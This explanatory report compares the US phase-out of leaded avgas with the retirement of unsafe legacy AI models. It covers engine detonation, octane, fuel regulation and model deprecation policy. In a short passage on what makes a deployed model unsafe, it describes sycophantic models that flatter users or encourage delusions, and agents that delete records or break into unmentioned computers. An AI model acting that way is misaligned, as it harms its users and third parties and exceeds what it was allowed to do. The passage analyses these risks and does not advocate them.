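# Phasing out leaded aviation fuel, and retiring unsafe AI models that some users cannot leave

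## What are leaded avgas and a legacy AI model?

Leaded aviation gasoline, or leaded avgas, is the standard fuel for small aircraft with piston engines. It contains tetraethyl lead (TEL), a compound that refiners once also added to car petrol. A legacy AI model is an older version of a model that people still use but that its developer no longer updates. Withdrawing either product can raise a similar difficulty when it does harm and most of its users could manage with something else, but a minority say they cannot.

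### The fuel and the fleet

Avgas is gasoline for spark-ignition piston engines, which power most light propeller aircraft and some helicopters. Jets and turboprops, including airliners, burn an unleaded fuel close to kerosene. The usual grade of avgas is 100LL. The number is its octane rating, a measure of how well a fuel resists detonation, and the letters stand for "low lead". The lead content is low only compared with older grades, which could contain up to 1.12 grams per litre. The 100LL specification allows 0.28 to 0.56. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, called the name a misnomer in *Options for Reducing Lead Emissions from Piston-Engine Aircraft* (2021), because any amount of lead in fuel can be too much for human health.

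Detonation, also called knock, is uncontrolled combustion of the fuel and air in a cylinder, and it can destroy an engine in flight. Adding a small amount of TEL to gasoline prevents detonation by raising the octane rating. Without lead, the rating of 100LL falls to about 94, enough for many engines but too low for the most powerful ones. An engine can safely burn fuel with a higher rating than it needs but not a lower one, as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator, explains in *Leaded Aviation Fuel and the Environment* (2019). One high-octane grade can therefore serve every piston aircraft, and since the early 1970s US airports have sold little else.

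About 222,000 piston aircraft were on the US register in summer 2026, and about 175,000 of them were active, according to the FAA's *Transition Plan to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026). They burned an estimated 180 million gallons of 100LL in 2023, or roughly a thousand gallons for each active aircraft. Avgas makes up only about 0.1 percent of the gasoline that US refineries produce. The aircraft typically carry two to ten people, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and their uses include recreation, pilot training, crop dusting, medical transport and flights to remote communities.

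Fuel use varies widely around the average of a thousand gallons. In 2011 the FAA reviewed nearly 2,700 data sheets covering every type of piston aircraft and engine on the register. It concluded that about 57 percent of the fleet could run on 94-octane fuel and about 43 percent needed 100-octane. But the aircraft that need the higher octane also fly the most. In 2010 the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association estimated that they burn up to 70 percent of all 100LL, a figure that the National Academies repeated with some caution. In the Academies' own account, about a quarter of the fleet uses more than half the fuel. So even if every owner who could do without lead stopped using it, more than half of the lead might remain.

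The FAA certifies each engine and aircraft design for particular fuels, and the operator may use only those. The fuels follow a consensus standard, a specification agreed by industry experts, which in the United States usually comes from ASTM International. To use a new fuel, an owner needs the FAA's permission by one of two routes. A supplemental type certificate (STC) is an approval to change a certified design, including the fuel it may use, and owners usually buy one from the fuel's maker. Under a Fleet Authorization, a newer procedure, the FAA tests a fuel itself and authorises it for many aircraft at once. A drop-in replacement would need neither, since it would meet the old specification and nothing else would have to change, but the FAA has concluded that no such fuel is feasible for 100LL.

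### Model versions and how they end

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as text, an image or software code. Its behaviour depends mainly on its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review with advisers from over 30 countries, distinguishes the model from the system around it, which may add a chat window, filters or a connection to other software.

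A model version is one fixed set of weights, offered under its own name or date. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, lists one version as gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07. It also accepts the short name gpt-5-mini, which looks like a different product. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer asked whether switching from the dated name to the short one would be a safe way to migrate. A reply explained that the short name only points to the dated model. Both names stop working on 11 December 2026.

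People use a model version in four ways. Many use a chat website or app, where the company decides which versions to offer. Businesses build the model into their own software through an API (application programming interface), which lets their programs call the model on the provider's servers. Their customers may never learn which version they are using. Other businesses go through a cloud reseller such as Amazon Bedrock, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service that offers models from many developers. Finally, some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download. Users run these open-weight models on machines they choose, and the developer cannot switch off the copies.

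Deprecation is the announcement that a model will be shut down. Shutdown, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls retirement, is the date on which requests to the model start to fail. The time between them is the notice period. Unless "safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline", OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, though previews may get only two weeks. Anthropic promises at least 60 days, according to its page *Model deprecations*. OpenAI gave only three months' notice for GPT-4.1, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, although the model seems to fall under the six-month promise.

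The meaning of "legacy" varies by provider. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* page defined a legacy model as one that no longer received updates and would be deprecated later. Anthropic uses the word in much the same way. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* uses it for a model that is already being phased out, with at least six months of availability left.

Shutdown also does not always end all access to a model. Anthropic told its customers on 30 September 2026 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on 30 November. The same model stays on Bedrock until 8 April 2027, though prices may rise from January. Existing customers can keep using it there, but new customers cannot start. This is a small case of grandfathering, which means exempting systems already in use from a rule that applies to new ones. Even after the end date, AWS allows a customer to make a private arrangement with the model's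 provider, and some developers may be able to get dedicated capacity from OpenAI. Anthropic has also committed to preserving the weights of its old models and hopes to make those models publicly available again one day.

Developers retire most AI models for reasons that have little to do with danger. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones, and in *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* it tells users that it has historically deprecated most models about a year after release. An ordinary retirement can wait a few months if customers need the time, though the old model will keep using some computing capacity. When a developer has found that a version still in use is unsafe, delaying its retirement harms people.

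### What makes a deployed model unsafe

Bengio and colleagues define a safe AI system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or malfunction. "Unlikely" is a matter of degree, and every widely used model has caused some harm. For a decision about retirement, a version is therefore unsafe if keeping it available causes substantially more harm, counting both probability and severity, than moving its users to the best alternative. This harm can arise in three ways.

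The model can hurt its user, for example by giving false medical advice or encouraging a delusion. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it tends to flatter or validate its users even when that means giving inaccurate or harmful information. A sycophantic model is awkward to retire because the people at risk may be the ones asking to keep it. One observer cited in VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* took the users' campaign to keep GPT-4o as evidence of the problem.

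A user can also use the model to harm third parties, for instance by writing fraudulent messages, attacking computer systems or getting help with a biological weapon. An old version may have weaker safeguards than its successors, and people have had longer to share ways around them, but it is usually less capable too. The relevant measure is marginal risk, the amount by which a model's availability increases danger beyond what other models and technologies already pose. Withdrawing the old version protects hardly anyone if criminals can get better help elsewhere.

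Finally, the model may do damage through its own actions when it works as an agent, a system that can plan, reason and use tools to carry out a task. An agent might delete a company's records or break into a computer that its user never mentioned, even if nobody intended harm. How much damage it could do depends heavily on what the user lets it access. The same version could be dangerous with access to a payment system and close to harmless when it only drafts text for a person to read.

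Bengio and colleagues also have a category for systemic risks, which covers effects on labour markets and human autonomy. This section leaves these risks aside because they come from the spread of AI as a whole, and retiring one version would barely change them if its users simply moved to the next.

An adult may accept a risk to himself that he has no right to impose on a neighbour, so it matters who is harmed. Lead from avgas largely harms people who never bought the fuel. The harm from an AI model falls sometimes on its users and sometimes on strangers, so a user's willingness to take the risk may not be enough to justify keeping the model available.

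### Who cannot migrate

In the strict sense, users cannot migrate if they have no workable replacement by the deadline. Most complaints about retirements probably come from users who could migrate but find it expensive, tedious or unwelcome. A firm, for example, may have to pay to rewrite its instructions to a model and retest its software. Someone who prefers the old model's tone may find its loss painful, but can still get the task done.

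In aviation, the share of aircraft that strictly need 100-octane fuel is probably smaller than the FAA's official figure of 43 percent, which is based on certification paperwork. Many aircraft certified since the early 1970s list only 100LL because airports sold no other grade when the manufacturer applied, and some of them have older, less powerful engines that would run well on lower-octane fuel. Swift Fuels, which sells a 94-octane unleaded avgas and so has a commercial interest, estimated that about 68 percent of the fleet could use it with the right approvals. The National Academies also thought it reasonable to assume that the true share was above 57 percent. Swift's estimate would reduce the group that needs 100 octane from 43 percent of the fleet to 32 percent.

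A replacement can also be approved but unavailable. The FAA has approved G100UL, an unleaded 100-octane fuel from General Aviation Modifications, Inc., for every airplane with a spark-ignition engine. When the National Academies prepared *Understanding the Transition to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026), two airports in the country sold it. An owner a thousand miles from either airport was allowed to switch but had no practical way to buy the fuel. A "workable" replacement therefore has to be available as well as approved, and whether someone can migrate depends on the date and on what suppliers do before then.

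It is harder to tell which users of an AI model cannot switch. An engine either tolerates 94-octane fuel or does not, but a business has no comparable figure for judging whether a new model will do the old one's job. OpenAI sensibly advises developers to run representative requests through both models and compare the outputs, speed and cost, but the customer must still decide whether the new model is good enough. Some cases are clear. A researcher halfway through a study of one version has no substitute for it, and Anthropic lists the loss to ongoing and comparative research among the downsides of retirement. Or suppose a hospital supplier needs nine months to have its product approved again after any change of model. It could migrate with a year's notice but not with six months'.

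Users who cannot migrate can still stop, since an aircraft can stay on the ground and a company can close a service. The strict definition covers users who would lose the function altogether if the fuel or model were retired. That loss matters more for an air ambulance than for a weekend flight.

### The question

In October 2023 the EPA determined that lead from aircraft engines contributes to air pollution that may endanger public health. The following year Congress directed the FAA to work with industry towards eliminating leaded avgas by the end of 2030, or 2032 in Alaska. An earlier deadline would have grounded more aircraft, but each year of delay adds lead to the air.

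The developer of an unsafe model that some customers cannot leave faces the same kind of choice, but usually alone and with months to act, where aviation has had decades. The developer must decide how much weight to give those customers when setting the retirement date, and whether their difficulty justifies keeping the model available and, if so, to everyone or only to them.

The analogy between the two cases needs testing, and no published work seems to set it out in full. It could fail at several points. Lead is one substance whose health effects have long been documented, while a model's harms are varied and harder to count. Fuel reaches aircraft through refineries, distributors and thousands of airports, whereas a company can cut off a model on its own servers in an afternoon. A piston engine may stay in service for half a century, and software is easier to change, though not always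 for the people who depend on it. If most users who say they cannot leave an old model turn out to need only a few more months, the avgas precedent will give much less support for delay.

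## Why do some aircraft engines need lead?

An engine needs leaded fuel if the mixture in its cylinders gets hot and dense enough for ordinary gasoline to explode instead of burning smoothly. Many small aircraft engines stay below that point. Others reach it because their designers relied on leaded fuel to get more power without more weight.

### How detonation starts

In a normal cycle, the piston squeezes a mixture of fuel and air, and the spark plugs light it just before the piston reaches the top of its stroke. A flame then crosses the cylinder in a few thousandths of a second. The burned gas expands and compresses the mixture the flame has not yet reached, called the end gas. This heats the end gas and starts the chemical reactions that lead to ignition, but the flame normally arrives before they finish. If the end gas is too hot, or has too long to react, almost all of it ignites at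 once.

That sudden ignition is detonation. The National Academies liken it to an explosion, with a supersonic flame front and a shock wave. Pressure waves bounce around the cylinder and heat the metal, sometimes until parts fail, as General Aviation News (2023) explained. The hotter metal also heats the next charge of fuel and air, so detonation tends to get worse. It can destroy an aircraft engine in seconds, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Fight Over Avgas*. Pilots can rarely hear the knocking over the propeller, so they usually miss the warning that lets a driver ease off.

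How much octane an engine needs depends heavily on its compression ratio, the volume of the cylinder with the piston at the bottom divided by the volume with the piston at the top. A higher ratio gets more work out of the same fuel but makes the end gas hotter. Misegades (2011), in *89.5 AKI was enough*, quotes Todd Petersen, whose company tested aircraft engines on car fuel, as saying that the FAA drew the line for "high compression" at 7.2:1.

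Turbocharging has a similar effect. A turbocharger uses exhaust gas to drive a compressor, which sends denser, hotter air into the cylinders. Hot cylinder walls and long periods at high power add to the problem. A car rarely uses full power for more than a few seconds, but an aircraft may climb at or near full power for many minutes, at a low airspeed that sends little cooling air over the engine.

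Designers accept these conditions because they have few other ways to get power from a light engine. For a four-stroke engine, the relation is

P = p × V × N / 120

where P is the power in watts, p is the mean effective pressure on the pistons in pascals, V is the total displacement in cubic metres and N is the engine speed in revolutions per minute. The 120 is there because each cylinder fires once every two revolutions and a minute has 60 seconds. A larger V makes the engine heavier. N cannot rise much, because the propeller usually sits directly on the crankshaft and loses efficiency as its tips approach the speed of sound. That leaves the pressure.

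The 200-horsepower version of the Lycoming IO-360, a common aircraft engine, displaces about 5.9 litres and makes its full 149,000 watts at 2,700 revolutions per minute. This requires a mean effective pressure of about 1.1 million pascals, or 11 times atmospheric pressure. At 5,400 revolutions per minute, an ordinary speed for a car engine, half that pressure would give the same power.

### What lead does in the cylinder

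A molecule of TEL is a lead atom with four ethyl groups attached. It breaks apart as the mixture heats up, and the lead forms a fine mist of oxide particles. The usual explanation is that these particles remove radicals, the short-lived molecular fragments that keep the reactions in the end gas going. With fewer radicals, the end gas takes longer to ignite on its own, so the flame reaches it first. The lead adds no useful energy to the fuel.

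The 100LL specification allows at most about half a millilitre of TEL per litre, and this small amount is enough to raise the fuel from roughly 94 octane to 100. Each further drop raises the octane by less than the one before. A refiner who wants to use less lead therefore has to start with a better and more expensive base fuel.

Lead would quickly coat the inside of the engine if nothing carried it away. Refiners therefore add ethylene dibromide, a "scavenger" that turns the lead into a bromide that can leave with the exhaust, which also helps put lead into the air. The National Academies note that lead still fouls spark plugs despite the scavenger, and that the scavenger produces an acid that can corrode the engine.

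Lead also lubricates the valves and their seats, but engine makers disagree about how much this matters. Lycoming requires an oil additive with unleaded avgas, while Continental, its main American rival, says its engines do not depend on lead for valve lubrication. In October 2023 the University of North Dakota reported that valve seats were wearing away in Lycoming engines running on UL94, the 94-octane unleaded grade. Lycoming investigated and concluded that the fuel might contribute under certain conditions, but the FAA says the root cause is difficult to determine. An oil additive may deal with valve wear, but there is no equally simple way to replace the six octane numbers lost by removing lead.

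### Measuring octane

The number in "100LL" is a motor octane number. To measure it, a technician runs the fuel in a single-cylinder engine whose compression ratio can be changed while it runs, and compares the fuel's knock with that of blends of two reference liquids. Iso-octane is rated 100, and heptane, which knocks very easily, is rated 0. A fuel that knocks like a blend of 94 percent iso-octane and 6 percent heptane is rated 94. American petrol pumps use a different scale, on which 91 corresponds to about 87 motor octane.

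Avgas has a second rating because pilots change the proportion of fuel to air in flight. They cruise on a lean mixture to save fuel and take off on a rich one because the extra fuel cools the mixture as it evaporates. The rich, or "supercharge", test forces air into a test engine running on a rich mixture and measures how much power the engine can make before it knocks. A score of 130 means the fuel allows about 30 percent more power than pure iso-octane. *Investigation of Reduced TEL Content in Commercial 100LL Avgas* (Wilkinson, 2010) lists the minimum ratings for 100LL as 99.5 on the lean test and 130 on the rich one.

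These tests do not fully capture what lead does in a real engine. The National Academies cite 2010 research that found some high-performance engines need a motor octane number above 100 if the fuel is unleaded, because TEL gives extra protection worth up to three octane numbers. *Determination of Minimum Fuel Octane Number Piston Aircraft Engines* (Ingram and Visser, 1993) pointed out that the standard certification procedures aimed at a 12 percent safety margin on leaded fuels, and that manufacturers would have to check whether those procedures suited unleaded ones.

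ASTM (2019) sets an individual engine's octane requirement one full number above the highest rating at which that engine still knocks. Fuel above the requirement is safe because octane measures only resistance to detonation, and an engine that needs 90 leaves the extra resistance of 100 unused. Fuel below the requirement may seem fine in cruise but detonate during take-off, when losing the engine is most dangerous.

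Using a higher-octane fuel than an engine needs raises maintenance costs when the extra octane comes from lead. The old 80-octane grade could contain at most 0.14 grams of lead per litre, so an engine designed for it may now burn four times that amount. Lycoming has doubled most maintenance intervals for aircraft that use only unleaded fuel, according to Flying Geek's *Unleaded Aviation Fuel* (2021), a pilot's blog.

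### Less room to adapt than a car

Modern car engines can tolerate poor fuel because a sensor detects knock and a computer delays the spark within a few cycles. The delay lowers the peak pressure and slightly reduces power. Most aircraft piston engines get their spark from magnetos, small generators that the engine turns and that keep working if the aircraft's electrical system fails. A traditional magneto fires at the same point in every cycle at normal running speeds, with no computer to delay the spark when the engine knocks.

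Cooling is also harder to control. Liquid coolant keeps a car's cylinders at a fairly steady temperature. Most aircraft engines rely on the air flowing past them, which saves weight but lets their temperature vary with the weather and airspeed. The cylinders are also large and the engine turns slowly, so the flame has farther to travel and the end gas has longer to react.

Losing power is a bigger problem in an aircraft than in a car because of how aircraft are certified. A car that loses 5 percent of its power accelerates a little more slowly. But a pilot relies on published figures for how much runway the aircraft needs and how steeply it can climb, and these assume the engine's certified power. With less power, a loaded aircraft might not clear the trees at the end of a short runway.

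Newer engines can produce high power on unleaded fuel. The National Academies cite Continental's turbocharged TSIO-550-K, which is certified for UL94, and two turbocharged series from the Austrian maker Rotax that can use 85-octane fuel. So only some designs of powerful piston engine need lead. But the US fleet changes slowly, because single-engine airplanes are nearly 50 years old on average and only about 1,000 new piston aircraft join the fleet each year.

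### Which aircraft burn the lead

The industry estimates that the 57 to 68 percent of piston aircraft that could use 94-octane fuel burn only about 30 percent of the avgas. The rest goes to aircraft such as the Cirrus SR20, a four- or five-seat airplane with a high-compression Lycoming engine. FLYING's *Report on Lead Emissions Reduction for Piston-Engine Aircraft Released* gives the SR20 as an example of an aircraft that needs 100-octane fuel.

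If 43 percent of the fleet burns 70 percent of the fuel, the average aircraft in that group burns about three times as much as the average aircraft outside it. The National Academies' alternative estimate is that a quarter of the fleet burns more than half the fuel, which also implies a ratio of at least three. The agreement is reassuring, though the two estimates may not be independent. Aviation Week's *Slowly But Surely, GA Moves To Unleaded Avgas* repeats the 70 percent figure as something "the industry says".

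The 70 percent figure may be too high. Pilot training accounts for about 40 percent of the hours that certified piston aircraft fly, according to the National Academies, and many trainers have lower-powered engines. The Cessna 172R and 172S, for instance, were already approved for UL94 before Swift Fuels got approval for its 100-octane fuel in them. High-performance aircraft burn more fuel per hour, so their share could still be 70 percent, but nobody seems to have measured it directly.

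The total amount of lead is easier to estimate. A US gallon is 3.785 litres, so 180 million gallons at the limit of 0.56 grams per litre contain

180 million × 3.785 × 0.56 ≈ 380 million grams

or about 380 tonnes of lead a year. Real fuel contains somewhat less than the limit. Samples in a 2010 survey averaged 0.47 grams per litre, which would bring the total down to 320 tonnes.

The National Academies estimate that UL94 could cut this lead by up to 30 percent if every aircraft able to use it did so. For the remaining aircraft they considered 100VLL, a "very low lead" grade with the same octane as 100LL and a maximum of 0.45 grams per litre, about 20 percent less. The FAA accepted it in 2011 for every aircraft that uses 100LL. The two cuts multiply, because the second applies only to the lead that the first leaves behind:

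0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56

So the amount of lead would fall by 44 percent, to about 210 tonnes a year. This matches the Academies' statement that the combined reduction could "exceed 40%".

The second cut could be smaller than estimated, because the estimate assumes that the average lead content would fall in proportion to the maximum, from 0.47 to about 0.38 grams per litre. If refiners complied by bringing every batch to just under the new limit of 0.45, the cut would be only about 4 percent, and 67 percent of the lead would remain. No refiner was making 100VLL when the Academies reported in 2021, perhaps because it needs costlier ingredients and nobody had a strong incentive to pay for them. The first cut depends on airports selling UL94 alongside 100LL, and many have only one avgas tank.

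### Changing the engine instead of the fuel

An owner could also modify an engine to run on fuel below 100 octane. The simplest mechanical change is to fit pistons that give a lower compression ratio, which reduces power. In the idealised cycle that engineers use to model a gasoline engine, efficiency is 1 − r^(−0.4), where r is the compression ratio. Lowering the ratio from 8.7:1, as in the 200-horsepower IO-360, to 7.2:1 would reduce efficiency from 57.9 to 54.6 percent, so the same fuel would produce about 6 percent less power. A 94-octane fuel would probably require a smaller change.

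The pistons are a minor part of the expense. Aviation Consumer's *Unleaded Avgas Q&A* explains that each combination of engine and airframe would need to be recertified, with performance tables from new flight tests. The FAA also requires a matching aircraft approval for any change to the engine.

Some engines lose less power than others when ignition is timed later. AVbrief's *Unleaded Fuel Update* reported that an engine on an unleaded test fuel kept its power after timing changes, with slightly higher exhaust temperatures. It is unclear how far this extends to other engines. One reader commented that a delay of 3 to 5 degrees had long been common on the 200-horsepower IO-360, but could reduce other engines' power by more than 5 percent of its rated level.

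Anti-detonation injection avoids the loss of power by spraying water and methanol into the intake when the engine is working hardest. As the liquid evaporates, it cools the mixture of fuel and air. Military aircraft used the method decades ago, and in the 1980s the FAA approved it for several civilian types, including versions of the Cessna 210 and the twin-engine Beech Baron. The National Academies estimated that a kit would cost a fraction of the price of a full engine retrofit, though each additional type of aircraft would still need expensive approval tests. The pilot also has to carry the fluid, and the system has to work at every take-off that depends on it.

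Replacing the engine with a diesel that burns jet fuel removes the need for avgas. But the FAA estimated that converting a small four-cylinder aircraft would cost about $100,000, when the average single-engine aircraft was worth about $60,000 and one built before 1984 less than $45,000. Diesels use roughly 30 percent less fuel for the same power. If both fuels cost $6 a gallon, an aircraft that burns a thousand gallons a year would save about 300 gallons, or $1,800, and the savings would take more than 50 years to cover the conversion. For an aircraft that burns ten times as much, they could cover it in under six. Conversion therefore makes most sense for the heavily used aircraft that emit the most lead, provided a suitable engine exists for them.

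Manufacturers have reason to be cautious about supplying new parts. A 1994 law ended their liability for most accidents 18 years after an aircraft's sale, but a new part starts a fresh 18-year period for that part. If an unleaded 100-octane fuel becomes widely available, the money owners have spent on modifications will have been largely wasted. For most owners it is cheaper to keep burning leaded fuel while they wait for the unleaded one. The National Academies concluded that a retrofit programme for the old fleet did not look promising.

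## Why did aviation keep lead for decades after cars gave it up?

In the early 1970s American refiners put lead in nearly all car petrol, and most cars had engines designed for it. By 1988 refiners were using less than 1 percent as much lead as in 1970, and in 1996 it became illegal to sell leaded fuel for road use. Regulators applied the change to new cars first, let the old ones wear out, and gradually lowered the lead content of leaded fuel. They put no comparable pressure on aviation, where most of these measures would also have been harder to carry out.

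### How cars gave up lead

The United States first required unleaded petrol to protect catalytic converters. The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970 required new cars to emit 90 percent less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel. Manufacturers planned to meet the limits with catalytic converters, which clean the exhaust but stop working if lead coats them. In January 1973 the EPA ordered petrol stations that sold at least 200,000 gallons a year to offer an unleaded grade from July 1974, in time for the 1975 models. Oil companies sued, but a federal appeals court upheld almost all of the rule in *Amoco Oil Company et al., Petitioners, v. Environmental Protection Agency* (Wright, 1974). Writing for the court, Wright noted that making petrol without lead was fairly easy and cheap, and that the industry's difficulty was the lead left in its pipes, tanks and trucks.

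In December 1973 the EPA also issued limits on lead in petrol to protect public health, especially that of city children. Petrol then contained 2 to 3 grams of lead per gallon, which added up to about 200,000 tons a year, according to EPA (1996). The limits took effect in 1979, after several postponements.

| From | Limit on lead for large refineries |
|---|---|
| October 1979 | 0.8 grams per gallon, averaged over leaded and unleaded petrol |
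| October 1980 | 0.5 grams per gallon, averaged in the same way |
| Late 1982 | 1.10 grams per gallon of leaded petrol |
| July 1985 | 0.50 grams per gallon of leaded petrol |
| January 1986 | 0.10 grams per gallon of leaded petrol |
| January 1996 | No leaded petrol for road vehicles |

Under the early limits, a refiner could comply by making more unleaded petrol without reducing the lead in the leaded grade. Lead use still fell because drivers replaced their old cars. Newell and Rogers (2003), in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*, put the decline at about 80 percent by the early 1980s and attributed the phase-out largely to this turnover.

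Small refineries often lacked the equipment to replace the octane lost by cutting lead, so from late 1982 the EPA let refineries trade lead rights. Under the limit of 1.10 grams per gallon, a refinery could make a million gallons at 1.3 grams if it bought rights from another that made a million at 0.9. About three-quarters of refineries bought or sold rights in a typical quarter, according to EPA Journal's *Phasing Down Lead in Gasoline* (1985). In 1985 refiners could also bank rights by cutting lead early, then use or sell them until the end of 1987. They had banked about 9 billion grams by that September, and the EPA expected banking to save them $226 million.

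Enforcement was weak. GAO's *EPA Program to Assist Leaded-Gasoline Producers Needs Prompt Improvement* (1986), an audit for Congress, found that the EPA did not verify the refiners' figures. One company had overstated its production and used about 300 million grams too much lead. The EPA had identified 25 possible violations of the banking rules but had not yet acted on any of them.

Selling the two fuels side by side also let drivers put leaded petrol, which was cheaper, in vehicles that needed unleaded. When EPA (1985) announced the 0.10-gram limit, it reported that 16 percent of those vehicles were running on leaded. Partly for this reason, its forecast of lead use in 1988 was 67 percent higher than its 1982 forecast for the same year.

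Owners of older cars could buy leaded petrol for more than 20 years after unleaded went on sale, though with less and less lead in it. They worried mainly about wear to the valve seats, which manufacturers began hardening as standard only around 1970. According to GAO, the EPA estimated that engines designed for leaded fuel needed 0.04 to 0.07 grams of lead per gallon, so the limit of 0.10 grams left some margin. Most vehicles may not have needed even that much. The US Army ran 7,600 vehicles, many of them built before 1970, on unleaded petrol for three years and found only three cases of valve-seat wear. The EPA knew less about farm machinery, which works harder than a car.

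By 1995 leaded petrol made up 0.6 percent of sales. When the ban took effect, the EPA told owners of older cars to use unleaded petrol of similar octane, with a lead substitute if the engine worked under heavy loads, so the ban forced hardly anyone to give up a car. Aircraft engines that needed 100 octane had no unleaded alternative in 1996.

### A ban that stopped at the road

The 1990 law behind the ban covered fuel for "motor vehicles", meaning vehicles designed to carry people or goods on a street or highway. EPA's *Prohibition on Gasoline Containing Lead or Lead Additives for Highway Use* (1996) confirmed that refiners could still sell leaded fuel for aircraft, racing cars, farm equipment and boats. The ban never covered aircraft, though people in aviation usually call this an exemption. Because the ban mentions only motor vehicles, its wording does not support Smithsonian magazine's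 account, in which Congress banned lead in off-road fuels and aviation lobbyists then found that aircraft fell outside the definition.

The EPA also lacked the power over aviation fuel that it had used on car petrol. As the National Academies explain, the Clean Air Act lets it regulate fuels for road vehicles and for "nonroad" vehicles and engines, but the Act's definitions leave out aircraft. For aircraft, the EPA can only limit engine emissions. It must first consult the FAA and make an endangerment finding, a formal judgement that the emissions contribute to air pollution that may endanger public health or welfare. The President can also block a standard that the Secretary of Transportation considers a safety hazard. The FAA can control the fuel itself, but has no duty to do so until the EPA has made its finding.

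Aircraft manufacturers had no technical reason to ask for unleaded fuel either. Car makers needed it because lead would have ruined the catalytic converters on their new models, but piston aircraft have no converters.

### A fleet that outlasts its makers

A rule requiring all new aircraft to use unleaded fuel would have worked far more slowly than the one for cars. US manufacturers built only 883 piston aircraft in 2019, some of them for export, according to EPA's *Finding That Lead Emissions From Aircraft Engines That Operate on Leaded Fuel* (2023). At that rate, replacing the active fleet would take almost 200 years.

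Aircraft production was much higher when cars were giving up lead. In 1978 alone, US factories built 17,811 piston airplanes, equal to about a tenth of the aircraft now active. In 2011 they built 668. Many aircraft from the 1970s are still flying, so a 1975 rule requiring new engines to run on unleaded fuel could have freed a large part of today's fleet from needing lead, though some designs would have had to be heavier or less powerful. Slow turnover explains why the problem is hard to solve now, but not why regulators didn't act when production was highest.

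The approval system makes it harder to switch existing aircraft to another fuel. A driver could use a different pump, but an aircraft owner needs approval for the particular design, and the company that built the aircraft may no longer exist to help with the tests.

Thousands of aircraft owners got approval in the 1980s to use ordinary car petrol, but most can now make little use of it. Car petrol now contains ethanol, which corrodes aircraft parts. Refiners also rely on the ethanol to raise the octane rating, so the petrol without it is rated too low for most aircraft. They had no reason to keep making car petrol that suited a few pilots.

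### One tank, one fuel

A petrol station can sell several grades of fuel, but many airports have only one avgas tank. Those airports will almost always choose 100LL, because it suits every engine and a 94-octane fuel does not.

If the roughly 13,100 airports that most piston aircraft use shared the country's 180 million gallons equally, each would sell about 14,000 gallons. Suppose that at one of these airports, aircraft needing 100 octane buy 70 percent of the fuel, as is typical. If the airport switched its tank to a 94-octane unleaded grade, it would lose up to 9,800 gallons of sales, while staying with 100LL would lose it none. It could buy a second tank and sell both fuels, but it would gain few sales, because the 4,200 gallons of unleaded would mostly go to pilots who already buy 100LL there.

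The result hardly depends on the 70 percent figure. If only a tenth of sales went to aircraft that needed 100 octane, unleaded fuel would still lose customers that leaded fuel would keep. A minority of engines can therefore determine what every aircraft at the airport burns.

The National Academies found that refiners and distributors also have an incentive to supply only one grade of fuel, because a second would split a small market without enlarging it. The choice of 100LL then reinforced itself, because aircraft certified only for that grade needed special approval to use any other.

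The EPA ended a similar pattern in the car market by ordering stations to stock unleaded petrol, but it exempted those selling less than 200,000 gallons a year. An average airport sells about 14,000. A comparable order could have covered the busiest airports, which can more easily pay for a second tank, but would have exempted most others.

### A small market and the fear of lawsuits

Airlines and the armed forces used leaded avgas on a large scale into the 1950s, then largely moved to turbine engines. The remaining customers were mostly small operators, so a refiner could earn little by inventing a new fuel. Avgas use has declined since then, but too slowly to solve the problem. The FAA forecasts that consumption will fall by only 3 percent between 2026 and 2041.

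In 2012 an FAA committee concluded that "no market-driven reason exists to move to a replacement fuel", as Popular Science's *Why does airplane gas still have lead in it?* reported. The committee cited the small and shrinking market, the cost of approval and the risk of liability. Producers may also have had profits to protect. Papaefstathiou (2026), in *The Last Leaded Fuel, Part 2*, a pilot's case for unleaded fuel, cites an analyst's estimate that avgas earns $200 million to $300 million a year in profit. That would be $1.10 to $1.70 a gallon, a surprisingly high margin, so the claim needs more evidence than one analyst's estimate.

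Liability discourages engine makers in particular from approving a new fuel. A company that does so may face lawsuits over engines it sold decades ago, and it earns nothing from the fuel. Lycoming has written that it "generally does not support the STC process", according to Papaefstathiou. If an engine fails on a newly approved fuel, lawyers can easily blame the approval, but a family living near an airport would find it much harder to show which aircraft, if any, had harmed their child. Changing the fuel therefore carried more legal risk than keeping it.

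### From petition to finding

In October 2006 the environmental group Friends of the Earth petitioned the EPA to make an endangerment finding for piston aircraft, or to study their emissions if it lacked the evidence. The EPA asked for public comment in 2007 and 2010, measured lead in the air at some airports and used computer models to estimate it at others. It planned to propose a finding, positive or negative, by 2017, but missed that date.

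The legal test does not explain such a long delay, because the Clean Air Act requires only that aircraft contribute to the pollution, not that they be a major source of it. The EPA had judged lead from cars to be a serious health risk in 1973. But a finding that aircraft met the test would oblige the FAA to act on the fuel, and there was no replacement fuel for the whole fleet. The two agencies may have been waiting for each other, judging by what two people told Popular Science. Chris D'Acosta, the chief executive of Swift Fuels, thought the EPA was waiting for the FAA to find a workable fuel. Peter White, who helped lead the FAA's search for one, said it would probably take a push from a regulator such as the EPA to force a transition.

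The small quantity of lead may also have made the problem seem less urgent. A year's avgas contains roughly 320 tonnes of lead, less than 0.2 percent of what refiners put in car petrol in 1973. But once cars had switched to unleaded petrol, avgas was the largest remaining source of lead emissions in the country.

In their 2021 report, the National Academies left possible EPA rules out of their policy options because nobody knew whether the agency would issue a finding. They asked the EPA to publish an update on its progress and warned that the technical challenges should not "become an excuse for inaction".

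The EPA proposed a positive finding in October 2022 and received more than 53,000 comments, all but just over 600 of them from organised campaigns. It issued the final finding in October 2023, 17 years after the petition. According to EPA's *Regulations for Lead Emissions from Aircraft*, the EPA must now propose and issue limits on lead emissions from aircraft engines, and the FAA must set fuel composition standards that control or eliminate those emissions. The finding itself did not ban or restrict leaded fuel.

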